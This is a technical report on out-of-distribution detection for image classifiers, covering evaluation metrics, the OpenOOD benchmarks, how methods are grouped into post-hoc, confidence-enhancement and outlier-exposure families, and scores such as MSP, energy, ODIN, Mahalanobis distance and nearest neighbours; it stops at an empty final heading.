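# Post-hoc, confidence-enhancement and outlier-exposure methods of out-of-distribution detection

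## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

An image classifier assigns every input to one class from a fixed list chosen by the people who train it, even when the picture shows something that isn't on the list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging such inputs. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the trained classes and OOD if it belongs to none of them. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Without a detector, the classifier labels each selfie as a dish. The same failure is more serious in a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters an object absent from its training data.

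Post-hoc methods score the outputs of a trained network, confidence-enhancement methods change how the network is trained, and outlier-exposure methods also train it on examples of outliers. All of them give each input a single score and compare it with a threshold.

### From logits to a decision

A neural classifier computes its answer in stages. The earlier layers turn the input into a vector of activations, the penultimate features. The last layer takes a weighted sum of those features for every class, which gives one raw score per class; these scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

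$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities sum to one across the $K$ known classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". The exponential also exaggerates small differences between logits. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and raising the top logit to 6 gives its class 97.6%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an experiment in which a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits was fed random noise. The network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

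A confident prediction is therefore weak evidence that the input belongs to any known class. But Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that OOD inputs tend to receive lower top probabilities than correctly classified ID inputs, even when both are high, and a detector can exploit a gap like that. It computes an OOD score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. Despite the name, a higher OOD score here means that the input is more likely ID:

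$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) > \lambda, \quad \text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } S(x) \le \lambda$$

Setting the threshold $\lambda$ requires no outliers. *DSDE* (2024) describes scoring a set of ID examples and setting $\lambda$ at a low percentile of their scores. At the fifth percentile, the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and wrongly flags the other 5%. This amounts to a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the input came from the training distribution. The user can choose the false-alarm rate on ID inputs in advance, but not the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, because that depends on the scores of inputs nobody has collected yet.

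When the detector flags an input, the system might ask for human help, move to a safe state or decline to predict, depending on the application. Accepted inputs still go to the classifier for a label, and a detector would be a poor choice if it made the classifier much worse. Researchers therefore also track ID accuracy, the share of ID test inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

### Change of class and change of style

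Semantic shift introduces a new class, as when a classifier of animals is shown a car. Covariate shift keeps the same classes but changes how the inputs look, through lighting, style or image quality. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In the notation of *COOkeD* (2025), with $X$ for inputs and $Y$ for labels, semantic shift changes $P(Y)$ so that new classes appear, while covariate shift changes $P(X)$ for classes the classifier already knows. The two overlap somewhat, since inputs from new classes also look different.

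Most work in the field wants detectors to flag semantic shift and let covariate shift pass. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the benchmark paper behind many of the comparisons in this literature, defend that choice by pointing to people: someone sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not mark a blurry dog as something unknown. There is a practical cost too. If a system withholds its prediction whenever the detector fires, then a detector that fires on blur throws away correct answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds that engineers design architectures and data augmentation precisely to keep predictions steady under such changes, so reading those same predictions for signs of covariate shift works against the design. (The same paper doubts that a supervised model's features or logits are a sensible basis for detecting semantic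 shift either.)

There is a good argument for the opposing view, because some covariate shifts make the task impossible without changing the list of classes, as when a photograph is so dark that no label could be right. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuum from benign corruption to artefacts this severe, and argues that a safe system must detect the severe ones. Yang and colleagues agree for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should predict only on data just like its training data. They propose more broadly that a detector should flag whatever the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to. That seems right, and it means that what a detector should flag depends on the application.

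Zhang and colleagues define a distribution over pairs of input and label as OOD when nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the ID distribution has essentially none. A car labeled "car" is OOD for a dataset of animals because it has zero probability there. Read literally, the definition also makes a sketch of a dog OOD if the training distribution contained no sketches. To exclude such cases in image classification, they count an image as OOD only if its true class is not one of the ID classes. This report uses OOD in the same sense, except where a change of style or quality is named.

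### AUROC and FPR95

Papers mostly report results using two metrics. One is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn ID input has a higher score than a randomly drawn OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on that curve shows the true and false positive rates at one threshold, and the curve covers every possible threshold, so the metric doesn't depend on the choice of a single one.

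FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, the one at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. An FPR95 of 40% means that the detector wrongly accepts four in ten OOD inputs.

Papers differ on whether ID or OOD is the "positive" class. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, but the choice can change FPR95 a great deal. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the definition above, with ID as positive, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) still does. *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines FPR95 as the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the true positive rate is 95%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, calls OOD the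 positive class but sets the threshold where the detector correctly classifies 95% of the ID data.

A made-up example shows how much FPR95 can depend on which class is treated as positive. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is about 91% whichever class is positive. With ID as positive, the FPR95 is about 25%. With OOD as positive, the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and the detector wrongly flags about 61% of ID inputs. The detector is the same in both cases, and converting one FPR95 into the other requires the full ROC curve.

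### When outliers are rare

If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% catches 60 of them and misses 40. Because its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 495. So 60 of its 555 flags are right, or about 11%, and a person checking them would go through roughly eight false alarms for every real outlier.

The detector and threshold stay the same in every row below; only the mix of inputs changes.

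| OOD inputs in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| 100 | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 10 | 6 | about 500 | 1% |

In the third row, even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise 495 false alarms while catching all 100 outliers, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. The false alarms arise because the threshold accepts only 95% of ID inputs. Accepting 99.9% would cut them to about ten, but FPR95 does not measure how many outliers the detector would still catch at that setting.

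AUROC doesn't reflect any of this, because it compares one ID input with one OOD input at a time, as though the two kinds were equally common. AUROC and FPR95 each stay the same across all four rows. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, blame an intuitive misreading, in which people see a 5% error rate as small and forget that it applies to the much larger group.

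A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are right, depends on how common true positives are in the data. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured one detector's precision on three pools of data. It was 100% in a pool where every item was a true positive, 91% where 82% were, and 18.3% where only 10.5% were. Averaging the results from the first two pools would have predicted 95.5% for the third, while Bayes' rule, applied with the third pool's own rates, predicts 17.7%.

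Some papers therefore also report AUPR, the area under a curve of precision against recall (the share of positives that the detector finds). AUPR depends on the mix of ID and OOD inputs in the test set. SSB-hard, one of the largest OOD test sets for ImageNet, has 49,000 images, which researchers compare with 45,000 ID images, so the resulting AUPR applies to a setting where about half of all inputs are OOD. Earlier benchmarks for models that keep adapting during use also fixed the OOD share of every batch at 50%, according to *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026). Someone deploying a detector needs to estimate the OOD share of their own inputs, which no benchmark can supply.

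### The OpenOOD benchmarks

Before common test suites existed, nearly every paper chose its own outliers. OpenOOD is a shared codebase and set of benchmarks meant to end that practice. Version 1.5 defines four tasks, with 10, 100, 200 and 1,000 known classes.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Training outliers | Validation outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet |
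| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 | part of OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | none | part of OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of objects and animals. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. ImageNet-200 uses 200 of those classes and the same OOD test sets, so results with 200 and 1,000 classes can be compared directly.

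Near-OOD sets are harder for detectors than far-OOD sets, but Zhang and colleagues separated the two differently for CIFAR and ImageNet. They sorted the CIFAR sets by content. The near-OOD images show specific objects, as CIFAR's own images do, while the far-OOD images show digits (MNIST and SVHN), surface patterns or scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 even come from the same parent collection, so they differ in little besides their classes. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to sort the sets this way, so Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how well existing detectors performed on each, which makes near-OOD harder than far-OOD on ImageNet by definition.

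The test sets also contain mistakes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, count an image as OOD for ImageNet-1K only if no object from any of the 1,000 classes appears in it, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found known classes in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images, 25.6% for Textures, 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for iNaturalist. If the SSB-hard images that contain known classes scored just like ordinary ID images, a flawless detector would reach an AUROC of only about 79% on that set, with an FPR95 near 40%. These are rough bounds, because an image with a known object in the background may well score lower than an ordinary ID image, but they are a reason not to treat a modest SSB-hard result as pure failure. To avoid such mistakes, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a test set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and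 checked each image by eye.

In-distribution test sets can also contain out-of-distribution images. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 images from ImageNet's validation set that an earlier relabelling project had failed to assign to any of the 1,000 classes, and identified 655 that definitely showed something outside those classes. They also object that sets such as NINCO take their outliers from other sources, so a detector might respond to a difference in style and be credited with detecting a new class.

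OpenOOD 1.5 also includes "full-spectrum" versions of the two ImageNet benchmarks. These add corrupted, restyled and resampled images of known classes to the ID test data, and a detector scores lower if it flags them as OOD.

The last two columns of the table list outliers that researchers may use before the test. Validation outliers are for tuning a method's settings, and training outliers are for training the network itself. Neither may share classes with the test outliers, because the test is meant to measure how the system responds to kinds of things it has never seen. If a network has trained on pictures of bottles as "unknown", detecting bottles in the test is an ordinary supervised problem. The first version of OpenOOD had this overlap. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR, which left the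 597 classes of TIN-597. Separate classes can still look alike, however, and TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet.

Overlap between the test outliers and the ID classes distorts the score in a different way. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, to a document benchmark that used memos as the OOD class although the network had trained on memos. The detector had correctly ranked them as familiar. Removing memos from training raised the AUROC on the same test to 91.1%. Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairings of ID and OOD datasets for signs of this overlap and found them only in CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is a hard pair for other reasons.

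Zhang and colleagues provide no training outliers for ImageNet-1K, their largest benchmark, because they found it too difficult to collect images that belong to neither the 1,000 known classes nor the classes in the test sets. The benchmark therefore has no results for methods that train on collected outliers.

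## What separates the three families?

The three families take their names from the 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues, where they cover only part of the field. The July 2022 revision of that survey has four main branches that differ in how they recognise an unknown input. Classification-based methods use a classifier trained on the known classes. Density-based methods fit a probability model to the ID data and flag inputs it gives low probability. Distance-based methods flag inputs that lie far from the known classes, usually in a space of network features. Reconstruction-based methods train a network to compress and rebuild ID inputs, and flag inputs it rebuilds badly.

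In the survey's taxonomy, post-hoc detection, confidence enhancement and outlier exposure are the three kinds of "output-based" method within the classification branch. That branch has five other groups, including Bayesian models and methods that generate their own outliers. By a count of the survey's table, 39 of its 85 works on OOD detection belong to the three families.

Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data*, cite the survey but divide all existing OOD detection methods into these three categories. This works because they define the categories by what happens to the network, regardless of what the detector computes. Even a detector that measures distances can be classified by whether the network was retrained for it.

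Zhao and colleagues also write that outlier-exposure methods "can be treated as specific confidence enhancement methods". This is right by their definitions, because confidence enhancement covers any retraining or fine-tuning with a modified loss, and a network can learn from outliers only if its loss has a term for them. *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) divides the methods into just two groups, post-hoc and confidence enhancement.

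There are still good reasons to treat outlier exposure as a separate family. It requires finding or making outliers for training, and the result depends on how well they match the ones encountered later. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes the mismatch between the two as a large obstacle to real-world detection. The extra training data also rules out some comparisons. Yang and colleagues explain that open-set recognition, a nearly identical task with its own literature, discourages such data by design because it requires a theoretical bound on the risk of accepting unknown inputs.

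### Two questions

The three families differ in whether the method changes the network's weights and whether it trains the network on outliers. A post-hoc detector does neither. A confidence-enhancement method changes the weights using only ID data, and an outlier-exposure method changes them using outliers as well. Fine-tuning counts as changing the weights, even though it starts from a trained network. Zhao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with retraining on their synthetic outliers. For three ID datasets, fine-tuning gave average AUROCs 0.7 to 1.8 points higher.

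| Family | Access to weights | ID training data | Training outliers | Computing | Central assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Read only; some scores need just the logits | None for some scores; stored features or statistics for others | None | One pass through the network per input, sometimes plus a gradient computation or a search of stored features | A network trained only to tell the known classes apart already responds differently to unknown inputs. |
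| Confidence enhancement | Must change them | Labelled training set | None | A training run or fine-tuning | Training on the known classes alone can widen that difference, even for inputs nobody anticipated. |
| Outlier exposure | Must change them | Labelled training set | Collected or synthetic | A training run or fine-tuning, plus outliers to process or generate | What the network learns from its training outliers carries over to different outliers met later. |

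The families can be combined, because a retrained network still needs a score. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019) proposed a new loss for training on outliers in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and found that adding existing post-hoc detectors improved detection further. Such a system belongs to the outlier-exposure family, because reproducing it requires the outliers and the training run.

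### Where borderline methods belong

Several well-known methods have different places in different schemes. The last column below applies the two questions.

| Method | Place in the survey by Yang and colleagues | Group in OpenOOD 1.5 | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Post-hoc, density and distance | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| k-nearest neighbours | Post-hoc and distance | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |
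| DICE | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| Generalized ODIN | Confidence enhancement | Training without outlier data | Confidence enhancement |
| CIDER | Distance | Training without outlier data | Confidence enhancement |
| MOS | Label space redesign and large-scale detection | Training without outlier data | Confidence enhancement |
| VOS | OOD data generation | Training without outlier data | Outlier exposure |

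ODIN is a post-hoc method that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input before scoring it. Generalized ODIN also perturbs the input, but it depends on a special training objective, so using it on an existing network requires retraining. Yang and colleagues keep it out of the post-hoc group for that reason. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues report the same ID accuracy, 77.25%, for every post-hoc detector, because these detectors all score the same networks. Generalized ODIN, which is trained differently, has an accuracy of 74.46%.

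The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of each class, allowing for how the features vary. It appears in three places in the survey because the survey's branches group methods by what their scores measure, while the three families group them by what was done to the network beforehand. The detector is post-hoc because it leaves the network's weights unchanged. K-nearest neighbours, which measures the distance to stored training examples, is post-hoc for the same reason.

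CIDER also uses distances, but it first trains the network with losses that pull each class together and push different classes apart. This training makes it a confidence-enhancement method, although the label is awkward because CIDER trains without a final classification layer and so has no class confidence to enhance. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* calls its middle category "representation-based", which would suit CIDER better but would be an odd name for methods that only alter the logits.

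DICE is post-hoc even though it switches off the less useful weights in the network's last layer before computing a score. It does this without any training, and Zhang and colleagues list it with the same ID accuracy as the unmodified network.

The literature disagrees most about VOS, which creates artificial outliers in feature space and trains the network on them. Zhang and colleagues group it with methods that use no outlier data. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey organised around the conditions in which people use detectors, place it under training with ID data only. Both choices make sense for a reader who wants to know whether they have to collect outliers. Zhao and colleagues count synthetic outliers as outlier exposure, and Yang and colleagues, in the later journal version of their survey, also put collected and generated outliers under one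 heading. That seems the better choice here, because VOS shares the family's central assumption that the training outliers resemble the real ones. If they don't, the training may not help.

The choice also affects how the families compare. NPOS, a relative of VOS that makes weaker assumptions about how features are distributed, has a far-OOD AUROC of 94.49% on ImageNet-200. This is the best result among the methods OpenOOD classes as training without outlier data. If NPOS counts as outlier exposure instead, the best result for training without outlier data is LogitNorm's 93.04%. Within the outlier-exposure family, NPOS beats the original OE method, which trains on real outlier images and reaches 89.02%. VOS and NPOS don't need the collected outliers that ImageNet-1K lacks, but Zhang and colleagues didn't have the computing power to run them there, so the whole outlier-exposure family is missing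 from that benchmark.

A method can train on synthetic images without treating them as outliers. Mixup, a common form of data augmentation, blends two training images and blends their labels to match, so the network still learns to assign the result to known classes. Zhao and colleagues' own method blends about ten images and uses the result as an outlier, training the network to reject the classes that went into the blend. Mixup is therefore confidence enhancement, even though Zhao and colleagues discuss it under outlier exposure. They also put CSI, a method that learns by contrasting transformed versions of the training images, under outlier exposure, while describing its rotated images as in-distribution. CSI fits better under confidence enhancement, where OpenOOD also places it.

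Outliers can also be used before the test to choose a post-hoc detector's settings, such as how much to perturb an input, without training the network. According to Zhang and colleagues, some early papers, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, chose these settings using the test samples themselves. OpenOOD 1.5 instead tries a range of settings on separate validation data and keeps the one with the highest AUROC.

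These detectors are still post-hoc, because tuning them means choosing a few settings, not fitting millions of weights. But the settings are chosen using validation outliers, which come from the same collections (Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O) as some of the test images. A user with no outliers might get worse results than those in the benchmark, unless they choose a score with nothing to tune, such as the top softmax probability. The retrained networks have a similar advantage, because Zhang and colleagues use the same validation data to decide which saved version of a network to keep.

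### Other ways to divide the field

OpenOOD has four groups: post-hoc methods, training without outlier data, training with outlier data, and data augmentation. Augmentation is confidence enhancement by the two questions, because it changes training and needs no outliers. Listing it separately shows how much detection can gain from training techniques that were not designed for it. One such technique, AugMix, blends several distorted copies of each image. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH, a post-hoc detector, from 78.17% to 82.16% on ImageNet-1K.

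Lu and colleagues first divide methods by the user's access to the model. "Training-driven" methods require control over training, while "training-agnostic" methods start from a finished model. Lu and colleagues then split the training-agnostic group by whether the detector treats each input separately, as post-hoc methods do, or learns from the test inputs as they arrive. Some methods that learn from test inputs also update the finished model's weights. WOODS, for instance, trains on unlabelled inputs that contain a mixture of known and unknown classes. Lu and colleagues file it under test-time adaptation, while Yang and colleagues discuss the same idea under outlier exposure. It belongs to the outlier-exposure family because it changes the weights and learns from outliers, even if nobody has marked which inputs are outliers.

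Lu and colleagues give large pretrained models their own category and divide it by how many labelled examples the user has. The three families don't fit these models well. In the zero-shot case there are no training examples of the known classes, so there is no ID-trained classifier to leave unchanged or retrain. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* divides methods for text by the data they use: OOD data, ID data with labels, or ID data without labels. Someone who has normal documents but no categories for them can use the methods that need no labels, but none of the three families, which all start from a classifier.

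A scheme based on when each method does its work splits the post-hoc family in two. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, distinguish training-time, calibration-time and inference-time methods. An inference-time detector, such as the top softmax probability, can score inputs as soon as training ends. A calibration-time detector, such as Mahalanobis distance, first needs statistics computed from ID data. (A few are mixed: DICE works at inference time but has a calibration step.)

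The distinction matters most when the network keeps changing, because each update can make the stored statistics outdated. Gupta and colleagues tested 14 post-hoc detectors with 15 continual-learning methods, which are meant to teach a network new classes in stages without it forgetting the old ones. With CIFAR-100 split into ten stages, simple scores based on the logits or softmax probabilities were the most reliable. Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax, another detector that needs calibration, did substantially worse in almost every combination.

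Some of that gap may come from how the researchers adapted the detectors. At each stage they added statistics for the new classes without recomputing those for the earlier ones, so the detectors may have compared new inputs with features that the network no longer produced. Recomputing all the statistics would avoid this, but it requires keeping the old training data and processing it again after every update.

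## What do post-hoc detectors read from a fixed network?

Post-hoc detectors differ mainly in which of a fixed network's computations they use. Some need only the logits or the softmax probabilities. Others compare an input's penultimate features with those of the training data, alter the features before the last layer, or collect statistics from many layers. Each approach assumes something about how unknown inputs affect the network, and each assumption fails for some inputs. The papers that introduced these scores chose their own networks and outliers, so their results are better evidence of how a score behaves than of how it ranks against current methods.

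### Scores from the outputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline score. It relies on known inputs getting higher top probabilities than unknown ones, and it fails when an unknown input resembles one known class much more than the others. A network trained on handwritten digits gave images of printed letters an average top probability of 92%, slightly more than it gave random noise, and the AUROC was 85%. The AUROC was 75% for a text classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics and tested on five others.

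MSP can also be low for a known input. ImageNet has many classes that look alike, and a photograph that could show either of two dog breeds may get about 50% for each. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the maximum logit instead, which a close second choice doesn't reduce. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combined all the logits into one number:

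$$S_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_k z_k, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

(Strictly, the energy is the negative of this sum, so known inputs should have low energy and a high energy score.) The logarithm of MSP equals $S_{\text{max}} - S_{\text{energy}}$, so raising all the logits equally does not change MSP.

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 99.95% | 10 | 10.00 |
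| (3, −5, −6) | 99.95% | 3 | 3.00 |
| (10, 10, 1) | 50.00% | 10 | 10.69 |

The logits (3, −5, −6) are each 7 lower than (10, 2, 1). MSP is the same for both, while the maximum logit and the energy score differ by 7. The dog that fits two breeds equally well (last row) has an MSP only half as high, but the other two scores still mark it as familiar.

The extra information in the energy score helps when known inputs produce larger logits overall, as they often do. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN house number whose top probabilities are almost equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, but whose energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD sets, switching from MSP to energy on the same CIFAR-10 network cut the average FPR95, the false-positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks inputs overall,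 rose by only one point, to 91.9%, and it fell on Textures and SVHN.

The results for the maximum logit are also mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it performed almost the same as MSP on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 90.2% and 90.1%. For a network trained on the 365 scene types of Places365, it raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of this gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of other kinds of scene, a harder and more realistic test, it rose from 61% to 64%.

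The overall level of the logits is also not guaranteed to be meaningful. Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$, which depends only on differences between logits. Adding 7 to every logit for one image changes neither the prediction nor the loss, so two networks could give identical probabilities for every image and still have very different energy scores. Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs because training tends to lower the energy of ID data. Their results suggest that this tendency is real, but the loss doesn't enforce it.

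The energy score can also mislead because it combines the logits of every class. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that OOD inputs tend to have a lower top logit than ID inputs but higher logits for the remaining classes. The higher remaining logits raise the energy score and can outweigh the lower top logit. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives a known image a logit of 10 for one class and 0 for the others, and gives an unknown image 6 for one class and 3.2 for the others. The energy scores are 10.04 and 10.12, so the unknown image looks slightly more familiar. MSP (95.7% and 1.6%) and the maximum logit (10 and 6) both rank the images correctly.

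### ODIN's temperature and perturbation

ODIN divides the logits by a temperature $T$ and moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the top probability:

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

The OOD score is $S(\tilde{x};T)$. At the usual temperature of 1, the top probability depends mostly on the closest rival class. At a high temperature, each exponential is nearly a straight line, and the score becomes approximately

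$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j}(z_{\max} - z_j)}$$

so what matters is the average gap between the top logit and all the others. Take the logits (10, 8, 0, 0), which might come from a dog that looks a little like a cat and nothing like a car or a truck, and (10, 6.8, 6.8, 6.8), from an image with no clear second choice. At $T=1$ the top probabilities are 88.1% and 89.1%, so the dog looks less familiar. At $T=1000$ they are 25.14% and 25.06%, and the order is reversed. The numbers are very close together, but a detector needs only their order. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced ODIN, shows this contrast between a CIFAR-10 dog and an image from Tiny ImageNet.

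But changing the temperature doesn't recover the overall level of the logits. The vectors (10, 2, 1) and (3, −5, −6) have the same top probability at every temperature. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes using the average gap as a score. It also finds that the mean logit is often similar for ID and OOD inputs. Where that holds, the gap should rank inputs in much the same order as the maximum logit.

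The perturbation uses a different signal, the size of the gradient. To a first approximation, it raises $\log S$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. ID images tend to have larger gradients, so an ID image usually gains more than an OOD image with the same starting score. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

With both changes, ODIN reduced the FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network on cropped Tiny ImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%, using settings tuned on held-out images from the same outlier set. The gain was much smaller when the unknown classes were more like the known ones. For a network trained on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and tested on the other 20, the FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

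### Distance from the training features

The Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treats each class as a cluster in feature space. It stores the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary around their class averages. For an input with penultimate features $h$, the score is

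$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The covariance gives more weight to directions in which features vary little. A displacement of 2 contributes 16 to the squared distance along a direction with standard deviation 0.5, but 0.25 along one with standard deviation 4.

The method assumes that every class forms a Gaussian cluster and that all the clusters have the same shape. Sharing one covariance is partly a practical necessity. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that the estimated covariance of a single class is unusable if the class has fewer examples than there are features. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, has 2,048 penultimate features, but ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class.

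Lee and colleagues justify assuming that each class's features form a Gaussian cluster by showing that such clusters, if they share a covariance, lead to a classifier of exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also work well on clusters of other shapes, so its success doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of each class and rejected the hypothesis that they were normally distributed. The approximation can still be useful, since Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to its nearest cluster was about as accurate as using the network's own softmax.

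Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) splits the distance into contributions from each independent direction in feature space. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones, the OOD inputs were clearly farther out along the 120 directions where features varied most. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which made up much of the total distance and obscured the difference. The full distance gave an AUROC of 75.0%.

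Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_c \big[ D_c(h) - D_0(h) \big]$$

Here $D_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ and $D_0$ is the distance to the overall Gaussian. Directions in which the classes don't differ contribute about equally to both, so they cancel, which raised the AUROC to 81.1%. Plain Mahalanobis distance remains weak on near-OOD inputs, as *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) again found.

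The subtraction can discard evidence that an input is unknown. If an unknown input is ten standard deviations out in a direction unrelated to the known classes, that deviation adds 100 to both distances and cancels out of the relative score. The correction is also unnecessary when most features already separate the classes. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained vision model on CIFAR-100, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.4% against CIFAR-10, and the relative version had 93.1%.

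K-nearest neighbours makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters. It stores the features of the training images, scales each vector to length one, and measures how far the test input is from its $k$-th closest stored neighbour:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\left\| \frac{h}{\|h\|} - \hat{h}_{(k)} \right\|$$

where $\hat{h}_{(k)}$ is that neighbour's scaled vector. The assumption is only that OOD features lie far from the training features. Sun and colleagues found the scaling essential. On one CIFAR-10 network, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. The averages conceal large differences in both directions. On SVHN, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 9.2% and nearest neighbours 28.0%, while on Places365 the figures were 83.5% and 47.8%.

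Scaling discards the length of the feature vector, so an unknown input with weak features that point in a familiar direction looks ordinary. The detector can also wrongly flag rare kinds of known input. With $k=50$, the value chosen for CIFAR-10, if a subtype has only 20 training images, a new example's fiftieth neighbour lies outside the subtype, and the detector may flag the example as unknown. Unknown classes that resemble known ones are also hard to detect with this score. Even on a network trained to keep each class compact, the detector accepted 38.8% of CIFAR-100 images as CIFAR-10, compared with an average of 11.1% on five easier sets.

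### Clipping and rescaling activations

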